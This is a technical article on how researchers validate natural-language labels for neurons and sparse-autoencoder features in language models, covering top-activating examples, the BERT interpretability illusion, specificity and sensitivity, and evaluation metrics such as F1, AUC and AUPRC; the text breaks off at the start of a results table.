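# Validating Feature Labels Beyond Top-Activating Examples

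## What a feature label is and how it is made

A feature label is a short description, in ordinary language, of what one small part of a neural network responds to or does, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Labelling is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. Researchers need labels because the parts themselves produce only numbers, and they usually write a label after reading the texts on which a part is most active. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat any such description as a hypothesis. This seems right, because a label based on a handful of texts is a prediction about every other text and can be wrong.

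### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or sometimes fragments of a single character. In each layer, it computes long lists of numbers for every token, and the last layer's numbers determine which token it predicts next. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions in a feed-forward layer, the part of each layer that transforms every token's numbers separately. The neuron's value on a given token is its activation, and the neuron "fires" when that value is above zero. Anyone with access to the model can run a sentence through it and print the neuron's activation under each token.

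Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If that is what happens, researchers should label the combinations rather than individual neurons, and they have to find the combinations first.

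### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first in order to find those combinations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic. Write $x$ for the list of numbers that the model holds at one token, in their case halfway through its layers. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns $x$ into one activation for each feature $i$:

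$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of weights and $b_i$ is an offset, both of which the autoencoder learns in training. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the offset is −2, a weighted sum $w_i \cdot x$ of 5 gives the feature an activation of 3, and a sum of 1.5 gives an activation of exactly zero.

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original numbers by adding up feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its feature's activation:

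$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training then adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with every feature that is on, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. (The length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ closes a loophole. Without it, training could shrink every activation and lengthen every direction to match, which would lower the penalty and change nothing else.)

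The penalty keeps each feature inactive on almost all text. A nonzero activation always adds to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss only on tokens where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds. On other tokens, training tends to push the encoder's sum below zero, and ReLU then sets the activation to zero. In the three autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The smallest had about one million features, so its average feature fired on fewer than one token in 3,000. The largest had 34 million, of which 65% did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens. Other designs enforce sparsity more directly. The TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps a fixed number of features per token.

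Nothing in these formulas refers to meaning. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest of the three dictionaries, and it had only that number until somebody looked at what activated it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training does not supply the interpretation in any of this family of methods, so a person or a model has to add names afterwards.

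### The shape of one feature's activations

A feature's activation is zero on nearly every token of a large corpus. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The feature can therefore fire on at most about 0.16% of tokens (0.13 divided by 0.81).

Most of the remaining values are weak and a few are strong. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe their features as heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but more common than in a bell curve. A feature can respond to different things at different strengths. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones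 also occurred on similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments.

Not every feature has this slope. Gao and colleagues report anecdotally, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), that the distribution often has several humps, especially in a model's early layers. Features also differ greatly in how often they fire. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran ten million tokens through Gemma 2 9b, an open model from Google, with autoencoders of 131,000 features per layer. On average, 30% of a layer's features fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. A researcher may have very little text to read when labeling these features.

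To distinguish weak from strong firing, researchers rank a feature's nonzero values and divide the ranking into quantiles. They leave out the zeros because otherwise almost every band would contain only zeros. If a feature fires 2,000 times in a corpus, the lowest 200 values form the bottom decile and the highest 200 form the top decile. Each band holds the same number of firings but may span a different range of values. For some tests, Bricken and colleagues instead used 11 intervals of equal width between zero and the feature's maximum. When the values have a heavy tail, most firings fall into the lowest few of these intervals, and the top one may contain only a handful.

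### From a corpus to a sentence

People cannot label millions of features by hand, so the usual solution is an automated pipeline. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* for the neurons of the older model GPT-2. One language model, the explainer, writes the label, and another, the scorer, tests it, though the same model can do both. The steps are easiest to follow with a real feature that Paulo and colleagues use to illustrate a later version.

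First they run the corpus, ten million tokens of web text, through the model and its autoencoder and store each feature's activations. This feature's activation is zero on nearly all of the text, including a passage about frozen pizzas and snacks. It is nonzero on a few passages: "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back", and "were forced to retreat".

Next they choose the examples that the explainer will see. Their standard setup uses 40 passages of 32 tokens each, and the feature fires in every passage. Markers surround the tokens where the feature fires, and the activation strengths follow in brackets. They instruct the explainer, here the open model Llama 3.1 70b, to describe concisely what the marked text has in common. For this feature, it wrote a sentence about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position".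 Labeling a million features this way would cost about $200.

The last step tests the label. The scorer receives the label and some passages, without their activations, and has to identify the passages on which the feature fires. In a five-passage example from Paulo and colleagues, the scorer selected the passages about needing to go back, the term "regression" and game species that something had driven, and rejected those about a baritone and students entering.

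These test passages must be held-out examples, ones that the explainer was not shown when it wrote the label. A worked example in the explainer's instructions shows why. It contains three passages, with the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked, and the model answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The label "common idioms" would also fit all three passages, but testing the feature on a new passage with a gloomy idiom would help distinguish between the two labels. Bricken and colleagues similarly require that the scorer receive no information about the true activations except through the label, because otherwise a good score might reflect leaked information.

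In the original method, the scorer predicts an activation strength for every token, and in later methods it answers yes or no for a passage or for the marked tokens. The choice of examples matters at least as much as the form of the answer.

### Why the strongest examples became the usual choice

Bills and colleagues built their labels from the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly, and others applied the same method to sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues, who describe the method in full, took one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, rescaled the feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and kept the 20 fragments with the highest values. They gave GPT-4 five of these to write the label from. They then tested the label on another five highly activating fragments and five random ones in which the feature's activation varied.

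One good reason to use top-activating examples is that each one is guaranteed to show the feature firing, even in a small sample. The ten test fragments contain 640 tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a random sample of that size would probably include no strong firing of any but the most common features. A feature that fires on one token in 3,000 would fire about 0.2 times on average in 640 tokens of random text, so an explainer reading that text would usually have nothing to explain.

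Another reason is that, in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, a feature's effect on the model's predictions is close to proportional to its activation, so a strong firing matters more than a weak one. They admit that for larger models this argument rests on conjecture. It also doesn't establish the total effect of the weak firings, which are far more numerous. Bricken and colleagues checked this for the Arabic feature by weighting every firing by its strength, and most of the total came from Arabic text. That is reassuring, but only for one feature, which they chose because it was easy to analyse.

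Templeton and colleagues found that weak activations often keep some relation to a feature's label, as with the other bridges and monuments, so a label based only on the strongest activations can miss part of what the feature represents. They expect very weak activations not to mean much, however, and report that rounding these down to zero can make a feature more specific to its concept without much harm to the reconstruction.

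In 2025, Feldhus and Kopf still described the standard procedure as a model reading "max-activating samples". Not everyone has followed it. Bricken and colleagues showed their explainer examples from across the activation range, and Paulo and colleagues did the same. Testing a label on held-out examples does not by itself correct for a narrow selection. The five strong test fragments used by Cunningham and colleagues were new to the explainer, but they came from the same extreme end of the ranking as the five it had read. Of the 307,200 GPT-2 neurons that received labels in OpenAI's original work, just over 1,000 had a label that scored at least 0.8. In its summary of that work, OpenAI interprets such a score as meaning that the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence.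 They ask at least for correct predictions on unseen examples, both where the feature fires and where it does not.

### Responding to a concept and causing a behaviour

A researcher who labels a feature "errors in code" may be making either of two claims. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them. The first claim is that the unit fires on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. It can be wrong in two ways, since the unit may fire when the concept is absent or fail to fire when it is present. The second claim is causal, and says that the model uses the unit to carry the concept through to its output.

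A feature that responds to something in the text does not necessarily influence what the model writes. An autoencoder learns from activations alone, with no information about how the model uses them, so Bricken and colleagues accept that its features could reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in the network's function. Templeton and colleagues found that their code-error feature fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. They took this to show only that the feature responds to bugs. To find out whether it also influences what the model writes, they used steering, in which the researcher sets the activation by hand and watches the output.

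Some features make sense only on the causal reading. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, described one from a small model called Pythia in a July 2024 blog post. The explainer read the passages on which the feature fired and found "various function words and punctuation marks", which hardly describes a single concept. But the feature made the tokens "her", "she" and "herself" more likely to come next, so a fair label would be "promotes female pronouns". To test that label on input text, a scorer would have to work out at every point whether Pythia was about to favour such a pronoun, which amounts to simulating Pythia.

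## How the strongest examples mislead

A researcher who reads a unit's top-activating examples and labels it "song titles" is claiming that the texts share a pattern, that the unit responds to that pattern rather than to something else the texts have in common, and that it also does so when it fires weakly and in text from other sources. The label is correct only if all of these claims are true, but the examples directly support only the first.

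Labeling a unit from its top-activating examples can go wrong at every step. People sometimes see patterns in randomly chosen texts, so a pattern they find in the top examples may have nothing to do with the unit. If the top ten examples are all questions about the meaning of pop songs, they also share grammar and quotation marks, and the unit may be responding to either of those. A unit that fires most strongly on song titles may also fire weakly on other things, or just as strongly on a kind of text missing from the corpus.

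### The BERT experiment

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the first clear demonstration of the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an older language model from Google. The sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they kept the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a special token representing the whole sentence. They call each of the 768 positions a neuron, though these are part of the layer's output, not the neurons inside a feed-forward layer.

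The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly followed a different pattern in each dataset. In the Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, they were historical statements that opened with a date, such as one about a pilot in the Battle of Britain. In the novels, they described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

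To measure how often this happens, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mix of all 768 numbers), and the rest were sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus the sentences came from but not how the researchers had selected them.

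| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (25) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions (33) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The row for random directions casts the most doubt on top examples. We have no particular reason to think that BERT uses an arbitrary mix of 768 numbers to represent anything, yet the top ten sentences for such a mix looked as meaningful as a neuron's. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit stands for a concept. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The samples are small, at five to eight neurons per corpus, and the full analysis covers only the last layer. An informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

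### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that one cause is the narrow and unusual range of English in each corpus. A simple classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using the 768 numbers alone. The four corpora therefore occupy different regions of the space these numbers define, and the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each. These sentences can differ as much as the northernmost towns of Chile differ from those of Norway.

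This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. The paper proposes local coherence as the reason. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the top ten often come from one neighbourhood and share a topic whatever the direction encodes. To test this, the researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours, and scored the overlap between the two distributions from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0004). But both scores are very low, and the difference was not significant in two of the four corpora when each was tested alone. Local coherence probably contributes to the patterns, but this test doesn't show that it explains most of them.

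Some directions in BERT do have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose through five bands. Within a single corpus, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, against 1.7% by chance. It held in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. In their terms, a concept is "global" if it becomes more common along a direction from any starting point, and "dataset-level" if it does so only among the sentences of one corpus. A "local" concept forms a cluster with no direction of its own. A list of ten sentences looks much the same whether the concept is global, dataset-level or local.

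Unusual sentences worsened the illusion but did not fully explain it. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten examples for 56 neurons, and the most atypical 1% of the questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion remained even when the researchers removed the most atypical 10%.

The last cause is annotator error. The six annotators varied widely in how many patterns they saw, from fewer than 0.6 per set to 1.6. Automated explainers may have the same weakness, because they are usually asked what a set of texts has in common, which assumes that the texts have something in common.

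### Four faults in a label

A label that fits the strongest examples can be too narrow. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a neuron that fires most strongly on text about the Titanic. It can also fire weakly on text about other voyages, or about steam engines and other technology of the period, which the label "the Titanic" doesn't cover.

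A label can also be too broad, covering texts that don't activate the unit. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a case in which two features split mathematical vocabulary between them with no discernible principle. An explainer that reads either feature's top examples will probably label it "mathematical terms", which wrongly predicts that it fires on the other feature's half. The top examples don't reveal the error, because each feature looks coherent on its own. More ordinarily, a label is too broad because the explainer overlooks a restriction that all the examples share, such as a word fragment, topic or tone.

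Other labels are true of only one corpus, as "song titles" was for BERT's neuron 221. Adding more examples from that corpus, Quora, would not have helped, because they were questions of the same kind.

Finally, a label may describe only one of several things a unit responds to. OpenAI's original work listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic", meaning that it seemed to respond to only one thing. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues (2025) found that it also fires strongly on quantities and time periods, on personal experiences or opinions, and on indefinite articles before certain nouns. This fault can overlap with the previous one. If each corpus contains only one of the things a unit responds to, each will yield a different label, and all of the labels will be partly right.

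### Giving one unit several labels

PRISM, Kopf and colleagues' method, handles multiple meanings by grouping the examples before labeling them. It takes 1,000 excerpts of web text spread across the top 1% of a unit's activations and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the excerpts into five groups. A language model labels each group after reading its 20 strongest excerpts, so every unit gets five labels.

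A unit gets five labels even if it has only one meaning, so Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the labels are and treat near-identical ones as a sign of a single meaning. For instance, one neuron's labels mentioned units of time for almost every group. To check the measure, one of the researchers labelled the groups for six units without seeing the model's labels, then rated how mixed each unit was. These ratings correlated highly with the automatic measure. This is a modest check, since it covered only six units and had one judge, who was also an author.

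Kopf and colleagues tested the labels by having a model write new texts to fit each one, then calculating how often such a text activated the unit more than an unrelated text did. A useless label scores about 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scored 0.85 on average, while OpenAI's single labels scored 0.64. Part of this gap comes from having five attempts, because the best of five labels taken from other neurons still scored 0.65. The remaining improvement is large enough to suggest that clustering often finds a better label than the standard method. It is much weaker evidence that neurons typically have five meanings, because the average over all five labels was 0.65, which implies that the other four averaged only about 0.60.

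PRISM's advantage disappeared on sparse-autoencoder features. The best of its five labels scored 0.57 on features from GPT-2 Small and 0.54 on features from one of Google's Gemma models, while a rival method that also uses the model's output scored 0.57 and 0.58. PRISM also can't correct a label that is too narrow, because it uses only positive activations in the top 1%. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that its labels still depend on the corpus.

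Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, address both overly broad labels and features with multiple meanings. They replace the single-sentence label with a structured one made of components, which their explainer refines over several rounds, following a tree of revisions. They test labels on sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For example, if a feature fires only on cheerful idioms, a gloomy idiom would show that the label "common idioms" is too broad. An unrelated passage would not, because it neither fits the label nor activates the feature. Ma and colleagues report that the new format and the revisions improved the labels, and that the more similar negatives exposed biases in existing methods. However, a label that is too narrow could still pass this test, because the test doesn't look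 for activating sentences that the label leaves out.

### How many units have several meanings

One label per unit is usually enough if few units have several unrelated meanings. Cammarata argues that few do, at least among the neurons of modern language models. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and about 2–4% were not yet understood.

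*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many recent models compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers, one of which serves as a gate, and the product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Counting by poles accounts for both signs, which PRISM does not. But a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative then counts as two single-purpose poles, so the 90% is not the share of neurons that a single label would cover.

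The figure also depends on how much weak firing is included. Cammarata says that weaker activations mostly add related things. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. If so, the strongest examples usually mislead by making a neuron's meaning look too narrow, and unrelated second meanings are uncommon. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mix of meanings to neurons that pick up associations during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its top examples might look arbitrary to anyone who had not watched it develop. Other apparent second meanings come from the measuring tool. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things because it often fires when "boat" is about to come next, and the tool examined only the text before the firing.

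A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), grouped each neuron's firings in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by which other neurons drive it and use its output, treating the similarity of the texts as secondary. Most neurons had a single group or one whose effects far outweighed the others', though the paper describes some as "genuinely polysemantic". One neuron for Colorado, for example, also fires in rare cases for tornadoes. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

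That result would justify paying most attention to strong firing if it holds for other models. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, compared with about 7.8% in the experiment by Tigges and colleagues. In these models, a label that covers only the top few percent of activations would leave out firings that matter to the output. The choice of corpus can also mislead, because a neuron that has one meaning in the sampled text may have another elsewhere. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a reply to both Goodfire papers, the blogger testingthewaters notes that one reason to interpret models is to anticipate their behaviour in situations outside the training data.

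In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar conclusion by examining what each neuron contributes to a model's output rather than what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a different quantity from Cammarata's. It considers each firing separately, so it doesn't show whether a neuron responds to unrelated inputs on different occasions.

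A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, promotes the token "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. Someone who read only the inputs would see two unrelated topics, but the output has one obvious label. An existing automatically generated label describing when the neuron activates did not mention John.

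The sign of the activation also matters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the numbers that the model carries forward. A negative activation therefore reverses the sign of every number added. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when the activation is negative, and the reversed numbers promote "John". The texts where this happens are at the bottom of a corpus sorted by activation, so a researcher who read from the top would never reach them.

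## Specificity and sensitivity

Each of the two ways in which a label can wrongly predict a unit's firing has its own measure. Templeton and colleagues use the word specificity for how reliably the concept is present when a feature fires, and sensitivity for how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present. As conditional probabilities:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{fires}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{concept})$$

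A label that is too narrow has low specificity. An example is "the Titanic" for a neuron that fires on ocean liners in general. A label that is too broad has low sensitivity. The terms are easy to misread because making a label more specific in the everyday sense tends to lower its specificity.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs one million passages through a model. A feature fires on 1,000 of them, the labelled concept occurs in 800, and both happen in 400.

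| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Feature silent | 400 | 998,600 | 999,000 |
| Total | 800 | 999,200 | 1,000,000 |

The specificity is 400 out of 1,000, or 0.40 (top row), and the sensitivity is 400 out of 800, or 0.50 (left-hand column). Someone who read only the passages on which the feature fires could calculate the specificity but not the sensitivity.

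Both fractions have the same numerator, which can't exceed the number of firings, so sensitivity is at most the number of firings divided by the number of passages with the concept. A feature that fires on 1,000 passages has a sensitivity of at most 0.1 to a concept that occurs in 10,000. A researcher can therefore reject some broad labels for rare features using only a rough estimate of how common the concept is.

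The result also depends on what the researcher counts. A feature that fires only on the last word of "Golden Gate Bridge" has a sensitivity to the name of 1 if the researcher counts passages, but about one third if they count words.

Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity because running the model shows which passages activate the feature, and a judge only has to read them. Measuring sensitivity on ordinary text also requires finding passages that contain the concept but don't activate the feature. In the example, a person reading randomly chosen passages that don't activate the feature would go through about 2,500 to find one that contains the concept. Writing new text about the concept avoids this search, but Templeton and colleagues note that such text is hard to produce without bias.

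Sensitivity may be low because the label is inaccurate or because the feature fails to fire on inputs where it should, as *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) explains. A low score alone doesn't show which is the cause.

### Conflicting names

The standard statistical names for these fractions depend on what is treated as the prediction and what as the truth. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats the label as a prediction of whether the neuron will fire, so recall is the share of firings that the label covers, and precision is the share of the label's predictions that are correct. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data with known underlying features, instead treats each learned feature as a classifier for a known one, which swaps precision and recall.

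Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat the label as the prediction, though they call this choice arbitrary. They note that a 2015 study of image models used "precision" for what they call recall.

Paulo and colleagues also treat the label as a classifier. They define "sensitivity" as its accuracy on passages where the feature fires, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity, and "specificity" as its accuracy on passages where the feature is silent, or $P(\text{concept absent} \mid \text{silent})$.

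| Source | Share of firings with the concept | Share of concept passages with a firing |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | specificity | sensitivity |
| *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* | recall | precision |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Paulo and colleagues | sensitivity | precision |
| *SynthSAEBench* | precision | recall |

The difference can reverse the apparent meaning of a result. Paulo and colleagues report that labels based on top examples have "higher specificity, but lower sensitivity". Lower sensitivity here means that the labels miss more of the feature's firings, which Templeton and colleagues would call lower specificity.

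*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of the best-scoring labels from OpenAI's original work and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. This means the neurons fired on 64% of the test sentences that contained the labelled concept, and the concept was present in only half the cases where the neurons fired.

### Why a balanced test misses poor sensitivity

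Researchers often test a label on equal numbers of passages that activate the feature and passages that don't. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each per feature, choosing the non-activating passages at random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still follows this practice, using up to 50 of each.

In the worked example, a scorer who always recognises the concept would correctly classify 40% of the firing passages, because 40% contain it. Only 400 of the 999,000 silent passages (0.04%) contain the concept, so the scorer would correctly classify 99.96% of those. The two accuracies average 0.70. Guessing would average 0.50, so the label looks fairly good, although it misses most of the firing passages and applies to as many silent passages as firing ones.

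Almost all of the lost score comes from poor specificity. Write $s$ for specificity, $t$ for sensitivity and $r$ for the share of all passages on which the feature fires. The share of silent passages that contain the concept is

$$q = \frac{r}{1-r}\, s \left(\frac{1}{t} - 1\right)$$

and the expected score on the balanced test is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s + 1 - q)$. Sensitivity appears only in $q$, where the firing rate multiplies it, and here that rate is 0.001. If the concept occurred in 8,000 passages instead of 800, with the same 400 in common, sensitivity would fall from 0.50 to 0.05. The score would fall from 0.700 to 0.696.

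In practice the test would usually not detect even that much, because about 96% of random samples of 100 silent passages would contain no example of the concept. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives a similar case, in which a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, a test with five random passages has about a 0.5% chance of including one.

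Human judges have the same difficulty as models. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders for medical search, five medical experts used only the feature descriptions to judge 15 firing and 15 silent passages. Their averaged ratings were right on 27, and all three errors were on firing passages that they expected to be silent. This is good evidence that the descriptions cover most firings, though the 30 features came from the study's 60 best-scoring ones. It is much weaker evidence about sensitivity, unless the silent passages were close enough to the descriptions that they could have misled the experts.

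One remedy is to include hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the concept but on which the feature does not fire. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds as many as 50 passages on which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction fires. These passages make sensitivity errors easier to see, but the score then depends on how the researcher chose them and no longer estimates a share of ordinary text.

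### F1, IoU, AUC and AUPRC

Several scores combine both kinds of error in one number. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, which is low if either is low. Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the passages where both things happen by the passages where at least one does. In the example:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 400}{1{,}000 + 800} = 0.44, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{400}{400 + 600 + 400} = 0.29$$

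$F_1$ and IoU always rank labels in the same order, because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$. Unlike accuracy, neither counts the 998,600 passages where the feature doesn't fire and the label doesn't apply. This label's accuracy is 0.999, but a label that applied to no passage would score the same, because it would be wrong only on the 1,000 passages where the feature fires.

F1 and IoU require a yes-or-no answer for each passage. If the scorer instead gives its confidence that the concept is present, researchers can use the area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen firing passage gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting as half. If the scorer answers only yes or no, AUC equals the balanced score above, which is 0.70 in the example. It would still be 0.70 if the scorer read all million passages, so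 a larger sample would not solve the problem.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, starts by ranking the passages by the scorer's confidence. A threshold then moves down the ranking. At each step $i$, the calculation finds the share of all firings that lie above the threshold, $R_i$, and the share of passages above it on which the unit fires, $P_i$. The area is

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\, P_i$$

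*Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports a score of this type under the name "purity", which it takes from an earlier set of tests called FADE.

AUC and AUPRC compare false alarms, passages where the label applies but the feature is silent, with different totals. AUC compares them with all silent passages, so 400 false alarms out of 999,000 are negligible, while AUPRC compares them with all passages where the label applies, so the same 400 are half of 800.

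That advantage disappears if the researcher computes AUPRC or F1 on a balanced sample without correcting for the sampling. A sample of 100 firing and 100 random silent passages would contain, on average, 40 firing passages with the concept and 0.04 silent ones. The apparent sensitivity would be 0.999, and F1 would rise from 0.44 to 0.57.

### The NeuronEval framework

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng studied which scores researchers can rely on. They found that earlier work used many different scores, often without giving a reason. Their framework, NeuronEval, describes the evaluations in 19 studies in the same terms, so researchers can compare the scores directly.

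The activation vector $a$ holds the unit's activation on every input in a dataset. The concept vector $c$ holds a number for each of the same inputs, such as 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, or the share of human raters who saw it. A metric $M$ turns the two vectors into a score, $s_M(a, c)$.

Evaluations differ in the metric, the dataset, and whether each entry stands for a whole input or part of one, such as a token. They also differ in the source of the concept vector, which may be raters, existing annotations, a language model's judgements, or new inputs generated to fit the label.

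Oikarinen and colleagues usually count only a top fraction of activations as firing when a metric needs a yes-or-no value. A label can therefore score well on such a metric and still be wrong about weaker activations. Their framework also leaves out labels that describe a unit's effect on the model's output, though they consider these equally important.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. The dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" is all ones.

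| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature that fires on all pets and nothing else, the label "animal" has the same perfect specificity as "pet", so specificity alone favours labels that are too broad. Sensitivity alone favours labels that are too narrow, because "dog" and "cat" also score perfectly on it. Of these labels, only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

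### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests for any metric. In both, they start with a unit and its correct concept vector, corrupt the vector, and check whether the metric's score falls.

The missing-labels test imitates a label that is too narrow. It changes each 1 in the concept vector, which marks an input where the concept is present, to 0 with probability one half. The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad. If the concept is present in $m$ of $n$ inputs, the test changes each 0 to 1 with probability $m/(n-m)$, which doubles the number of ones on average. For a perfect label, the missing-labels test cuts specificity to 0.5 and leaves sensitivity at 1, while the extra-labels test cuts sensitivity to 0.5 and leaves specificity at 1.

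The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if it detected the damage in more than 90% of cases on both tests, for both real and simulated units. The real units came from eight settings, six with image models and two with the output neurons of GPT-2 models. Each output neuron predicts one token, so its label is known. The simulated units matched their concepts perfectly, and their firing rates ranged from about half of the inputs to one in 10,000.

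The results for ten of the 18 metrics, averaged over the eight real settings, show the pattern:

| Metric | Missing labels detected | Extra labels detected | Passed |
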